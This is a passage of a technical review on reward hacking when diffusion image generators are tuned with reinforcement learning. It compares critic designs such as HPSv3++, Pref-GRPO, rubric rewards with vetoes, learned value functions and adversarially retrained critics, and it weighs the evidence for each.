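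The only evidence for this comparison is example pictures, with no count of faults or human vote. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is also an easy case, because it is a weak generator whose pictures were in HPSv3's training data. HPSv3 may simply have changed the generator less in 300 steps.

A related experiment did use human votes, though it left the generators' weights unchanged. For each prompt, each critic chose the best of four generators, then repeatedly picked the best picture from a batch. Each new batch started from a noisy copy of the last winner. Across 100 comparisons, voters preferred HPSv3's final pictures to ImageReward's 87% of the time, and also clearly preferred them to PickScore's and HPSv2's. PickScore's final pictures were over-saturated, so even this mild optimisation exposed a bias in that critic.

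### HPSv3++: pictures from later in training

HPSv3's training images came from generators as their developers released them, not from generators that had already been trained against a reward for hundreds of steps. *HPSv3++*, from June 2026, tries to fill this gap in two stages.

For the first stage, the researchers had Qwen-Image, a strong generator missing from HPSv3's data, make six pictures for each of 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six twice, first for match to the prompt and then for aesthetic quality, which included anatomy, physical plausibility and over-smoothed skin. Both pictures in a pair come from the same generator, as they do in GRPO, so the critic cannot pick the winner by recognising which generator made it.

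The researchers then discarded a label if HPSv3 and a general vision-language model both disagreed with the annotator. This removes careless answers, but it also removes any case where a person noticed a fault that both models missed. Those cases would teach a critic the most about its blind spots. The test pairs come from the same filtered data, so the reported accuracies may be too high.

Training on new data can make a network forget old data. To limit this, each step computes one gradient g from the new pairs and another, h, from HPSv3's original pairs. If the two conflict, meaning that g · h is negative, the update removes the conflicting part:

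g − (g · h / |h|²) · h

Accuracy on matching pictures to prompts rose from 67.4% to 79.8% in this stage, while accuracy on HPSv3's own test set fell by only about one point.

The second stage uses pictures without human labels. Some come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image, three generators of different ability. Others come from six points in GRPO runs that tuned SDXL and FLUX.1-dev for up to 1,000 steps against the first-stage critic. The researchers noticed that a critic's scores spread out more on familiar kinds of picture than on unfamiliar ones, so they trained the critic to spread its scores within each group, and more strongly for pictures from later in a run. Further losses compare pictures from different generators and keep the spread within bounds, and training on batches of human-labelled pairs continues throughout.

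The finished critic takes the current stage of the run as an extra input and infers the generator's ability from the pictures. This weakens part of the argument for using a fixed critic, because the same picture can get different scores early and late in a run even though the critic's weights are frozen.

### How the researchers measured hacking

HPSv3++ offers three kinds of evidence that its critic reduces hacking. One is the spread of scores within groups. During a run, the standard deviation fell from 1.07 to 0.82 for HPSv3 and rose from 1.23 to 2.67 for HPSv3++. The paper interprets this as a sign that its critic can still tell good pictures from bad.

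A wider spread doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. A critic that doubled every score would double its spread without changing its ranking or GRPO's advantages. The training loss also rewards a wider spread later in the run. When the researchers kept the pictures fixed and changed only the stage given to the critic, the spread increased in 98.3% of groups.

The second kind of evidence comes from tuning three generators for 500 steps and measuring them with other scores:

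| Generator | Measure | Before tuning | Tuned on HPSv3 | Tuned on HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.870 | 0.825 | 0.903 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP similarity | 0.271 | 0.263 | 0.246 |
| Qwen-Image | GenEval | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.968 |
| Qwen-Image | CLIP similarity | 0.281 | 0.276 | 0.261 |
| SDXL | GenEval | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.831 |

(The table omits SDXL's CLIP similarity because the published starting value is identical to Qwen-Image's, apparently by mistake. The GenEval figure for untuned FLUX is also far above the 0.663 that Chen and colleagues measured, so only comparisons within this table are safe.)

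FLUX benefits most clearly from HPSv3++. Under HPSv3, its GenEval accuracy rose for 200 steps and then fell below the starting point, while under HPSv3++ it kept most of its gain. SDXL got worse under both critics, but less under HPSv3++. CLIP similarity fell further under HPSv3++ for both generators in the table. This may mean that the images match the prompt less well, or only that they contain more detail than a short prompt describes.

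The third kind of evidence is a human test in which twelve people compared pictures for 100 prompts from two versions of Qwen-Image. They preferred the version tuned on HPSv3++ to the one tuned on HPSv3 77.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the new critic is better under optimisation, although the test left out the untuned generator. The researchers report using fairly aggressive settings because the difference was harder to see under gentler ones. They acknowledge that generators may still exploit subtle structural errors and repetitive patterns.

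### Pref-GRPO: comparing pictures in pairs

Pref-GRPO changes how a critic's judgements become rewards. Wang and colleagues blame much of the hacking on GRPO's magnification of tiny score gaps, so they replace the score with a win rate. A vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think looks at every pair of pictures in a group and picks the better one. In a group of G pictures,

win rate = number of comparisons won / (G − 1)

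The best picture gets a win rate near 1 and the worst near 0. A score error of 0.001 now matters only if it changes which picture wins. A model that sees two similar pictures together may also judge them more accurately than one that scores each picture separately.

Win rates also limit the advantage a picture can get by exploiting the critic. Suppose one picture in a group of eight fools the critic and scores far above the other seven, whose scores are nearly equal. Its advantage under ordinary GRPO is about 2.6. With win rates, if the same picture finishes first in a strict ranking of the eight, its advantage is about 1.5.

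Pref-GRPO does not completely remove the magnification, because it still divides the win rates by their standard deviation. If the judge consistently ranks eight almost identical pictures from first to last, they get the same advantages as eight pictures of very different quality. Pairwise comparison helps such a group only if the judge's ranking reflects real differences in quality. It also does not correct a steady bias, since a judge that always prefers the more saturated picture will give the most saturated one a win rate of 1.

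Wang and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on several rewards and measured the results on GenEval and on UniGenBench, their own benchmark, in which the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks the details of each picture:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP similarity | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
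| UnifiedReward scores converted to win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 70.5 |

With HPSv2 as the reward, pictures became severely over-saturated around step 160 while the score kept rising. Training on UnifiedReward's scores produced unnaturally dark pictures. Pref-GRPO showed neither fault in the published examples.

The fifth row separates the effects of the two changes, since it uses the same scores as the fourth but keeps only their order. Wang and colleagues report that this alone greatly reduced the darkening, and conclude that comparison is the main stabilising factor. On UniGenBench, however, converting scores to win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from a better critic, although the conversion may have reduced hacking more than these benchmarks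 show.

Randomly reversing 10% of the judge's decisions lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.5 to 67.9. This shows that training can tolerate random errors by the judge, but the test didn't cover consistent bias. Comparing every pair of pictures also increased scoring time from 3 to 7 seconds per step with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of sixteen.

### Adding critics for particular faults

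A developer can also leave the preference model alone and add a critic for something it misses. HPS could barely tell clean pictures from faulty ones, so Hong and colleagues trained a fault detector, ArtifactReward, on about 200 examples. They then tuned a generator on both scores. On the WISE benchmark, GPT-4o rated the realism of the generator's pictures at 0.36 before tuning, 0.45 after tuning on HPS alone, and 0.58 after tuning on both.

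The gain is impressive for so small a dataset, and it does not come from ArtifactReward scoring its own results, because GPT-4o supplied the ratings. A few hundred examples may be enough when a critic needs to recognise only one kind of fault, but a critic trained on so few could miss unfamiliar faults.

Combining general-purpose scores works less reliably. Adding CLIP similarity to HPSv2 brought FLUX back to about its untuned level on UniGenBench, but Wang and colleagues still saw signs of hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer combination on FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator. It used a published recipe that trains on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP similarity, with stages that add object checks and text recognition. Two models judged the results against the untuned generator's pictures. Gemini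 3.5 Flash preferred the tuned pictures only 29% of the time, and GPT-5.4 preferred them 40% of the time. Training on all five rewards had made the generator worse, which is strong evidence against assuming that the flaws of several critics will cancel.

### Five million votes and a set of checklists

Ban and colleagues, of Arena Intelligence and the University of California, Los Angeles, then built their own combination. Users of the Arena leaderboard vote between pictures from two generators without knowing which generator made which. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter preference reward model on about 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 generators. They slightly altered the colours of the training pictures and added noise so the critic would depend less on such details.

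Even this critic failed when used alone. Its score continued to rise during training while picture quality levelled off and then declined. Ban and colleagues therefore added rubric rewards, in which a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about each picture:

- **Faithfulness.** A language model breaks each prompt into questions, about 18 on average, on whether the requested objects, colours, positions and styles are present. The reward is the share answered yes. If a requested object is missing, questions about its colour automatically count as no.
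- **Constraints.** These questions ask whether the picture contains things it should not, such as scenery behind an object that the user wanted on a plain background. They apply only to prompts that leave little room for invention, about 3,100 of the 10,000 training prompts.

The system rescales each reward by its mean and standard deviation over the batch, then adds the results with equal weight. The table shows how often Gemini preferred each tuned generator to its untuned version, using the Arena preference model. All runs of Ideogram-4, another recent generator, included an extra reward for text rendering.

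| Reward | FLUX.2-dev | Ideogram-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 26.6% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 40.1% |
| Preference, faithfulness and constraints | 64.2% | 55.3% |

Each result is the best of five checkpoints on the same set of prompts, so early stopping contributed and the figures are slightly too high. They are also imprecise, because the judges disagree. When preference and faithfulness were combined on Ideogram-4, the win rate was 57.9% with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 40.1% with Gemini. Training on faithfulness alone won only 36.6% of comparisons on FLUX.2-dev because it removed detail from the images.

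The combination still worked better with a better preference model. The win rate on FLUX.2-dev was 64.2% when the preference model was trained on the full set of votes, 60.7% with 100,000 votes, and 53.7% with 10,000.

### Vetoes against known hacks

Next, the researchers examined 205 failures of the tuned FLUX.2-dev and found two recurring hacks. The generator added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it turned illustrations into cinematic photographs. They wrote a detector for each. The photographic-style detector compares the picture with one from the untuned generator, because style drift is hard to detect from a single picture.

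The detectors act as vetoes. Let z be the rescaled preference reward and let v be 1 if a relevant detector finds a hack and 0 otherwise. The preference reward becomes

z − v · max(z, 0)

If a picture is flagged, a preference reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.8 stays at −0.8. A picture without the fault gets no bonus, so training gives the generator no incentive to find new ways to satisfy the detector. This design worked much better than adding the detector's output as another reward, which lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 52.6%.

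The vetoes did not raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them. With vetoes, the generator won more comparisons for clean text and fewer for composition. Averaging the weights of the two generators tuned with and without vetoes gave a win rate of 66.0%.

The human results come from live votes on the Arena leaderboard, which expresses them as Elo ratings:

| Generator | Untuned | Tuned without vetoes | Average of the two tuned versions |
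|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 ± 14 | 1190 | 1202 ± 13 |
| Ideogram-4 | 1204 ± 4 | 1224 ± 13 | – |

FLUX.2-dev's 69-point lead means it wins about 60% of direct comparisons. Ideogram-4's lead of about 20 points means it wins 53%, which was enough to put it ahead of every open model on the leaderboard in September 2026.

This is much stronger evidence than most studies of image critics provide, because people judged the pictures blind and the untuned generators had ratings on the same scale. It shows that training a generator against a fixed set of critics can produce pictures people like better. But the voters came from the same site as the votes used to train the preference model, so the result may not fully apply to other users.

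The human votes provide less evidence about the vetoes. Ideogram-4 was tuned without any. For FLUX.2-dev, the averaged version gained only 12 points over the one without vetoes, which is within the margin of error. Averaging two sets of weights can also help by itself. Most of the improvement that people noticed came from combining the preference model with the checklists.

### Can a list of known faults anticipate new ones?

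*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo et al., 2026) shows a picture optimised for HPSv3 that scores highly but does not follow its prompt. One example cannot establish how often this happens, but it does show that HPSv3 still has exploitable errors despite its wider data and larger network. HPSv3's annotation instructions may have contributed, since they told annotators not to judge only by how well the picture matched the text. The paper proposes a critic made of explicit rules, using human preferences to choose and weight them. Such a critic is easier to inspect, but it can check only what a person or model has written into the rules.

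Safeguards can also create faults. Ban and colleagues' generator, trained on preference and faithfulness, was given a prompt about toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and it added a solid wooden horse to the table. A solid horse makes it easier to answer yes to a question about toys, but it contradicts the prompt. The constraint questions reduced such additions, but applying them to every prompt also removed harmless backgrounds.

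A list made for one generator also may not suit another. Ban and colleagues saw no clear hacks that called for vetoes in the tuned Ideogram-4. But training could badly damage its ability to render text, so they had to add a reward that FLUX.2-dev had not needed.

The example with three kinds of picture shows why an incomplete list is risky. Suppose the critic now scores over-saturated pictures correctly, but 0.1% of the base model's pictures have some other fault. Their true value is −2, and the critic gives them a 3. At β = 0.5, about 10% of the best generator's pictures have the new fault, and the mean true value is still positive, at 0.53. A developer encouraged by this result might weaken the penalty to β = 0.25. Then 88% of the pictures would have the fault, and the mean true value would be −1.65.

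An audit done before the penalty is weakened could miss such a fault. If a fault accounts for 1% of failures, an audit of 205 failures has about a 13% chance of containing no example of it. General questions, such as whether a picture contains anything prominent that the prompt did not request, cover more cases than a detector for garbled text. But they still rely on a vision-language model to detect the problem, and that model also misses some problems.

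In practice, developers who take this approach train a generator, look for new hacks, add examples or detectors, and train again. The critic changes only between runs, and developers repair it only after a generator has learned a hack and someone has noticed.

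## Value functions that learn alongside the generator

Repairing a reward model between runs is slow, but in actor-critic training, a standard form of reinforcement learning, the critic changes during the run. This critic is a value function, which learns alongside the generator (the actor) and predicts a finished picture's score from a partly denoised one. Because it keeps adapting to the generator, it may seem to solve the problem of critics going out of date.

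### Why a frozen value function goes stale

HPSv2 gives a finished picture the same score whichever generator made it. The value of a partly denoised picture, by contrast, depends on how the generator will finish it:

V(xₜ, c, t) = average of r(x₀, c) over the ways the current generator finishes xₜ

*DiffusionRVGE* (Wang and Pang, 2026) defines value under the generator used to collect the current batch. When training changes the generator, the correct values change too, even if the reward model stays frozen.

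Suppose half the prompts ask for portraits and half for street scenes. At some early step, the base model's unfinished pictures of either kind go on to score 0.25 on average. After training, the averages rise to 0.33 for portraits and 0.27 for street scenes. A portrait that finishes at 0.31 is now 0.02 worse than expected, and a street scene that finishes at 0.28 is 0.01 better.

A value function frozen at the start still predicts 0.25 for both pictures, which gives advantages of +0.06 for the portrait and +0.03 for the street scene. Subtracting the average advantage over all pictures, 0.05, leaves +0.01 and −0.02. The update therefore encourages the disappointing portrait and discourages the good street scene. Such errors largely cancel over many batches, but they make each update less reliable.

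### From a prediction to an advantage

The value function learns by regression. Once the reward model has scored a finished picture, every partly denoised version of it becomes a training example with that score as the target. If φ stands for the value function's weights, the loss is

L(φ) = average of ( V_φ(xₜ, c, t) − r(x₀, c) )²

Liang and colleagues use this loss, as does *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026). Squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average outcome, so the network learns the expected score even though each target is a single score.

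The usual way to turn predictions into advantages is generalised advantage estimation. It starts with the change in the prediction at each step:

δₜ = V(xₜ₋₁) − V(xₜ), with the actual score in place of V(xₜ₋₁) at the last step

The advantage of a step is its own δ plus those of all later steps, with each later one multiplied by a further factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave

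advantage = r(x₀, c) − V(xₜ, c, t)

For example, take a picture that is finished in three steps and scores 0.31:

| Step | Prediction before the step | Advantage if λ = 1 | Advantage if λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

GRPO would give all three steps the same advantage. With λ = 0, each step gets credit only for the change it made to the prediction. This reduces noise, but a wrong prediction can credit the wrong step. Liang and colleagues set λ to 1 because denoising takes few steps and the reward arrives only at the end.

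With λ = 1, errors in the value function make the updates noisier but do not change their average direction. The value function contributes the term −V(xₜ) · ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) to the update. Averaged over the possible next pictures, this term is

−V(xₜ) · Σ p · ∇ log p = −V(xₜ) · ∇ Σ p = −V(xₜ) · ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. In practice the cancellation is only approximate, since the algorithms also clip and rescale the advantages.

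### HPSv2.1 as a value function

HPSv2.1 seems a natural starting point for a value function that has to predict HPSv2.1 scores. Liang and colleagues tested this by comparing value functions built from HPSv2.1, CLIP, BLIP and the diffusion model itself. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPSv2.1 reward for 300 iterations of 3,840 images each. The reward model stayed the same throughout.

| Value function built from | Final HPSv2.1 score | Time to compute values | Time for a training step |
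|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.332 | 33 s | 78 s |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.350 | 28 s | 52 s |
| BLIP | 0.361 | 35 s | 86 s |
| The diffusion model | 0.391 | 10 s | 20 s |

The untuned generator scored 0.173. DDPO, the stepwise method of Black and colleagues, reached 0.275 without a value function, and all four value functions improved on that. But GRPO, which has no learned value function and uses only the average score of several pictures for the same prompt, reached 0.378. This was better than reusing HPSv2.1 as a value function.

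The main problem is that HPSv2.1, CLIP and BLIP learned from finished pictures. To apply one of them to an unfinished picture, the program must first estimate the clean picture from the noisy one and decode it into pixels. Early in denoising, this estimate is a blur unlike the pictures these networks were trained on. Decoding also accounts for much of the extra time.

Networks such as HPSv2.1 were also built to rate a picture as it is, whereas a value function has to predict how good the finished picture will be. A blurred face is normal at step 5 of 50 and a bad sign at step 45, but a scorer that receives only the picture and the prompt cannot take the step into account. When Liang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, giving the last layers of their value function the step number raised the final HPSv2.1 score from 0.350 to 0.364.

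The value function starts as a copy of the generator, which already takes a noisy picture, a step number and a prompt as input. The version for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium adds small attention layers at three depths of the network to collect information from the picture, and a small network that turns the result into one number. It works directly on the compressed noisy picture, without decoding it.

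The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLIP, because its encoders were frozen while HPSv2.1 could adapt during the run. Each design also has only one reported result, so the gap between HPSv2.1 and BLIP may not be meaningful. The diffusion model's lead is larger and has a clear explanation.

### Training the value function first

A value function built from a diffusion model is inaccurate at first, because the original network outputs a picture-sized prediction instead of a single score. If the generator starts learning immediately, its first updates depend on almost arbitrary values. Liang and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, in which the generator makes pictures but only the value function learns.

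The warm-up experiment used GenEval as the reward, which gives a picture 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise. Without a warm-up, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached 0.542, below GRPO's 0.589. A warm-up of 15 iterations raised the result to 0.639.

Longer warm-ups helped less, with 0.614 after 50 iterations and 0.593 after 100. Liang and colleagues do not explain the decline. The value function may have fitted the base model's pictures so closely that it was slow to adapt once the generator changed. More simply, the warm-up may have counted towards the 300 iterations and left less time to train the generator.

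Liang and colleagues found that a value function shared by several rewards works better with a separate output for each. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1 and GenEval together. With separate outputs, the GenEval score was 0.499, compared with 0.424 when a single output predicted all three rewards. The CLIP similarity and HPSv2.1 scores also improved.

The choice of method also affected the balance between rewards. When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on the same three rewards, the value function led to a higher GenEval score than GRPO (0.924 against 0.771) but a lower HPSv2.1 score (0.313 against 0.339). Value estimates may help the generator improve faster on an all-or-nothing reward like GenEval than on a smooth one like HPSv2.1.

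### Primacy bias and TDPO-R

An earlier study, *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), looked for a cause of over-optimisation in the value function. It introduced a method called TDPO and a variant, TDPO-R, that periodically resets part of the value function.

At each denoising step, TDPO decodes the partly denoised picture into pixels. Its value function passes these through the reward model's encoder and then a small five-layer network to predict the final score. TDPO subtracts this prediction from the actual final score to get a "temporal reward", which equals the advantage with λ = 1. It also updates the generator separately for each denoising step, which gives 100 updates for every 256 pictures, compared with 2 in the standard version of DDPO.

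The HPSv2 reward rose much less when the researchers tuned a generator on HPSv2 but gave the value function the encoder from Aesthetic Score, an ordinary CLIP. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' finding that HPSv2.1 made a better value function than CLIP, although BLIP did better still in their test.

To measure over-optimisation, the researchers plotted the reward used in training against a second score not used in training. For example, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on Aesthetic Score and tracked ImageReward. They also trained on HPSv2 and tracked PickScore, and vice versa. At the same training reward, the method with the higher second score has probably exploited the reward model less.

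TDPO did better on these plots than DDPO and AlignProp. DDPO with 100 updates learned faster than the standard version but over-optimised more, so frequent updates alone do not explain TDPO's advantage. At an Aesthetic Score of about 7, DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for prompts such as "shark", while TDPO's pictures had more varied styles and settings.

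The researchers then looked for primacy bias, the tendency of a network in reinforcement learning to overfit its early experience. They measured how active each neuron in the value function was:

activity = neuron's average absolute output / average of this quantity over its layer

They called a neuron dormant if its activity was zero and active otherwise. Every ten rounds of training, they gave one group of neurons fresh random weights. The table ranks the results by how well ImageReward held up as Aesthetic Score rose, with 1 the best:

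| | Dormant neurons left alone | Dormant neurons reset |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons left alone | 2 (standard TDPO) | 4 |
| Active neurons reset | 1 (TDPO-R) | 3 |

Resetting the active neurons helped whether or not the dormant ones were also reset. This supports the primacy-bias explanation, because the active neurons hold everything the value function has learned. Resetting the dormant neurons made over-optimisation worse, with or without a reset of the active ones. The researchers suggest that dormant neurons act as regularisation, which limits overfitting. A neuron that always outputs zero has no effect on the prediction, so this probably means that a smaller value function led to less over-optimisation. The same neurons stayed dormant throughout the run, which fits this reading.

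TDPO-R also did better than a KL penalty on these plots, though a different penalty strength might have narrowed the gap. Resetting the active neurons in the generator's trainable layers failed because the generator lost what it had learned.

The reset results are available only as curves, so there is no precise figure for the benefit. There were no human raters, so the evidence consists of a few example pictures and automatic scores that share many errors with the rewards.

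### Later tests and alternatives

A later comparison by Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Do Less, Achieve More*, casts doubt on TDPO's advantage. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods on prompts naming simple animals, and measured the pictures when each run reached a fixed reward. LPIPS measures how much pictures differ visually, so a higher value means more variety.

| Target reward | Method | Hours needed | ImageReward | CLIP similarity | LPIPS |
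|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score of 7 | DDPO | 12.3 | 0.97 | 0.291 | 0.581 |
| Aesthetic Score of 7 | TDPO | 9.45 | −0.47 | 0.289 | 0.412 |
| PickScore of 22 | DDPO | 13.2 | 0.99 | 0.294 | 0.624 |
| PickScore of 22 | TDPO | 12.7 | 0.16 | 0.287 | 0.529 |

TDPO reached both targets sooner, but its ImageReward scores and variety were much lower. This contradicts the original study, which also compared ImageReward at equal Aesthetic Scores and found TDPO ahead. The two studies used slightly different base models and may have used different settings, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. Yan and colleagues were promoting an add-on for all of these methods, so they had no obvious reason to favour DDPO over TDPO. They did not list TDPO-R among the methods they tested, so the evidence that the resets help still comes from the original study.

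The AdaScope add-on trains the generator only on the middle denoising steps, after the composition has settled and before the reward levels off. With AdaScope, TDPO reached an Aesthetic Score of 7 in 4.37 hours, with an ImageReward of 0.07. This was an improvement, but still far below DDPO's ImageReward of 0.97.

TDPO's lead author soon tried an approach without a learned value function. In *Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) tuned SD-Turbo, which needs only a few steps to generate an image. SD-Turbo's estimate of the clean picture is already sharp early on, so an ordinary reward model can score it. The researchers scored the estimates at the first step, the last step and one intermediate step, then filled in the other scores according to how similar the pictures were. Scoring every step worked less well than scoring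 three, probably because the extra scores added noise.

Wang and Pang also avoid a lasting value network. For each unfinished picture, their method fits a linear rule to a set of finished pictures from the current batch. The rule predicts differences in score from differences between the pictures, which gives a direction in which to change the generator's output. Because the method fits new rules to every batch, they don't become outdated as the generator changes. In their tests, the method reached the same rewards 2.1 to 6.7 times faster than DiffusionNFT, a recent method that learns from both good and bad pictures.

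### A moving critic with a fixed target

The value functions in these studies change throughout training, but their targets always come from a frozen reward model. Joint training can therefore reduce errors in predicting the reward model's scores, or add to them if the value function learns badly, but it cannot correct the scores themselves.

The reward model in the earlier example gives a good picture 1 and an over-saturated one 3, although their true values to people are 1 and −2. If the generator finishes a certain half-denoised picture in each of these ways half the time, a perfect value function predicts the average score, 2. The over-saturated picture then gets an advantage of +1 and the good one −1, so training favours over-saturation. With the true values, the expected value would be −0.5, and the over-saturated picture would get an advantage of −1.5 and the good one +1.5. Better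 estimates of the reward model's average score only make training favour over-saturation more steadily.

A more accurate value function may therefore bring the generator to a hacked optimum sooner. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger optimiser makes flaws in the reward more visible, which fits their finding that a KL penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. In their HPSv2.1 experiments, the generator raised its proxy reward more in 300 iterations than it did with GRPO, but these results do not show whether people preferred the pictures.

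Resetting a value function could reduce over-optimisation at the same reward, even if the value function does not change the average direction of training. Many different generators can have the same average proxy reward, and some make much better pictures than others. Noise, clipping and update size all affect which of these generators a run of limited length reaches. The way the value function learns can therefore reduce or worsen reward hacking, even though it adds no information about what people like.

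Liang and colleagues also used the value function to guide sampling directly, using its gradient to move each unfinished picture towards a higher predicted score without further training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, one picture made this way scored higher on HPSv2.1 than the best of several ordinary ones, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it scored lower. The value function is then more than a baseline, and its errors can affect the pictures in addition to those of the reward model.

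Liang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning the HPSv2.1-based value function during the run lets it "stay aligned with human preference" while it adapts to the generator, but nothing in its loss supports this. The loss uses scores from the frozen HPSv2.1, not human choices, and HPSv2.1's annotators ranked finished pictures, not half-denoised ones. On finished pictures, a perfectly trained value function would reproduce HPSv2.1's scores, including the mistakes. *CoRe* (2026) describes a frozen reward model for video whose scores stayed high while the quality of the generator's output fell. A value function trained on those scores would have learned to predict high scores for the worse videos too, and correcting its predictions would have required retraining the reward model.

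## Third view: retrain the critic as the generator changes

As a generator trains, it keeps producing kinds of pictures that its reward model has never learned to score. Supporters of joint training therefore update the reward model on the generator's latest pictures.

The generator's own output is useful for finding the critic's mistakes. In the earlier example with three kinds of picture, the base model made over-saturated pictures 1% of the time. If annotators compared random pairs of its pictures, about 1 pair in 50 would set an over-saturated picture against another kind. After tuning at β = 1, 11% of the pictures are over-saturated, so about 1 pair in 5 would do so. The same number of judgements would then give about ten times as much evidence about the fault.

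A developer can correct the critic by training it to score reference images above the generator's pictures, or by asking people to compare the generator's latest pictures with each other. Recent work on image generation mostly uses reference images.

### How Adv-GRPO retrains PickScore

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, start from the observation that existing reward models give low scores to many high-quality pictures. Their method, Adv-GRPO, tunes Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3). The critic starts as PickScore, the preference reward model that learned from users of a web application. A different generator, Qwen-Image, supplies eight reference images for each prompt. Training then repeats these steps:

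1. SD3 makes 16 pictures for a prompt, taking 10 denoising steps for each.
2. The current critic scores them, and GRPO updates the generator in the usual way.
3. The program compares the average score of the generated pictures with the average score of the references.
4. If the generated pictures score higher, the program treats this as a sign of reward hacking and retrains the critic, with the references as positive examples and the generated pictures as negative ones.

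The run lasts 1,000 iterations. Retraining changes only the last two layers of PickScore's vision branch, the part that encodes the picture, at a learning rate one sixtieth of the generator's. The text encoder and the earlier vision layers stay as they were. The critic's loss is

L = −average of log R(reference) − average of log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the critic's score, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. This is the loss of the discriminator in a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which one network learns to tell real pictures from generated ones while another learns to fool it.

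Suppose the critic gives a reference image 0.6 and a generated picture 0.8. If R comes from a sigmoid, the usual function for mapping a score to between 0 and 1, the loss raises the reference's pre-sigmoid score with a gradient of size 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and lowers the generated picture's with a gradient of size 0.8, so the pictures the critic overrates most also change it most.

With unlimited training against an unchanging generator, the critic would reach

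R(x) = p_ref(x) / ( p_ref(x) + p_gen(x) )

where p_ref(x) and p_gen(x) are the probabilities of picture x among the references and in the generator's output. A kind of picture that makes up 2% of the references and 14% of the output would get 2/16, or about 0.13. At that point the score measures how typical a picture is of the references, whatever people think of it. Changing only two layers at a low learning rate limits how far PickScore moves in this direction.

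The trigger may start retraining late. Suppose the references in the three-picture example are all good pictures, which the critic scores at 1. The generator's mean proxy reward does not pass 1 until β falls to about 0.88. By then 14% of its pictures are over-saturated, and the mean true value of all its pictures is 0.29, below the base model's 0.37. Retraining can still work well. If it lowers the score for over-saturated pictures from 3 to 0 and changes nothing else, the best generator at β = 0.5 has a mean true value of 0.82, compared with 0.83 with fully correct scores.

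The trigger can also fire when nothing is wrong, because a generator that has become better than the references will outscore them too. In Mao and colleagues' reward curves, the generated pictures outscored the references throughout training. If the curves show the updated critic's own scores, the condition for retraining always held, so the critic kept changing and never scored the references above the generated pictures.

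### Equal scores, better pictures

The main comparison is with Flow-GRPO, which tunes the same generator against a frozen reward. Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore and, separately, on the accuracy of text in the pictures:

| Method | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SD3, untuned | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO on both rewards at once | 21.60 | 0.91 |
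| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Adv-GRPO and Flow-GRPO ended with almost the same PickScore, but evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality in 70% of comparisons. (The paper's results section reports this figure for quality, but its introduction reports it for aesthetics.) Because the scores were so close, a slower rise in reward cannot explain the preference, although it can explain such differences in many tests of the KL penalty.

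Twelve experts compared pictures from two different models for each prompt. They chose the better one for aesthetics, match to the prompt, and quality, which covered structure and freedom from visual faults. The main text describes 100 prompts for each reward setting, ten pairs of methods and 12,000 judgements. The appendix instead describes 100 questions, each answered by three experts, for a total of 300 answers.

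The 70% is clearly better than an even split whether each pair of methods received 30 votes or 1,200. The margin of error would be about 16 points with 30 votes and under 3 with 1,200. The larger count seems more likely, because some published percentages, such as 72.4%, cannot come from 30 or 300 equally weighted votes. Even with 1,200 votes, the true margin is wider than 3 points, because twelve people judged the same 100 prompts and their votes are not independent.

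Adv-GRPO compares less favourably with SD3, the untuned generator. Evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but Mao and colleagues report that training on PickScore still lowered image quality. Retraining the critic therefore repaired only part of the damage caused by training on PickScore. A developer who cared mainly about sound anatomy and clean detail might have done better to use SD3 untuned.

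The text-accuracy experiment produced a larger win over Flow-GRPO, 85.3% for aesthetics, but it doesn't test joint training. A text-recognition program doesn't model preferences that the adversarial loss could correct, so Mao and colleagues left it unchanged and added a second reward, the CLIP similarity between each generated picture and a reference image. The result shows that reference images help even when no critic is retrained.

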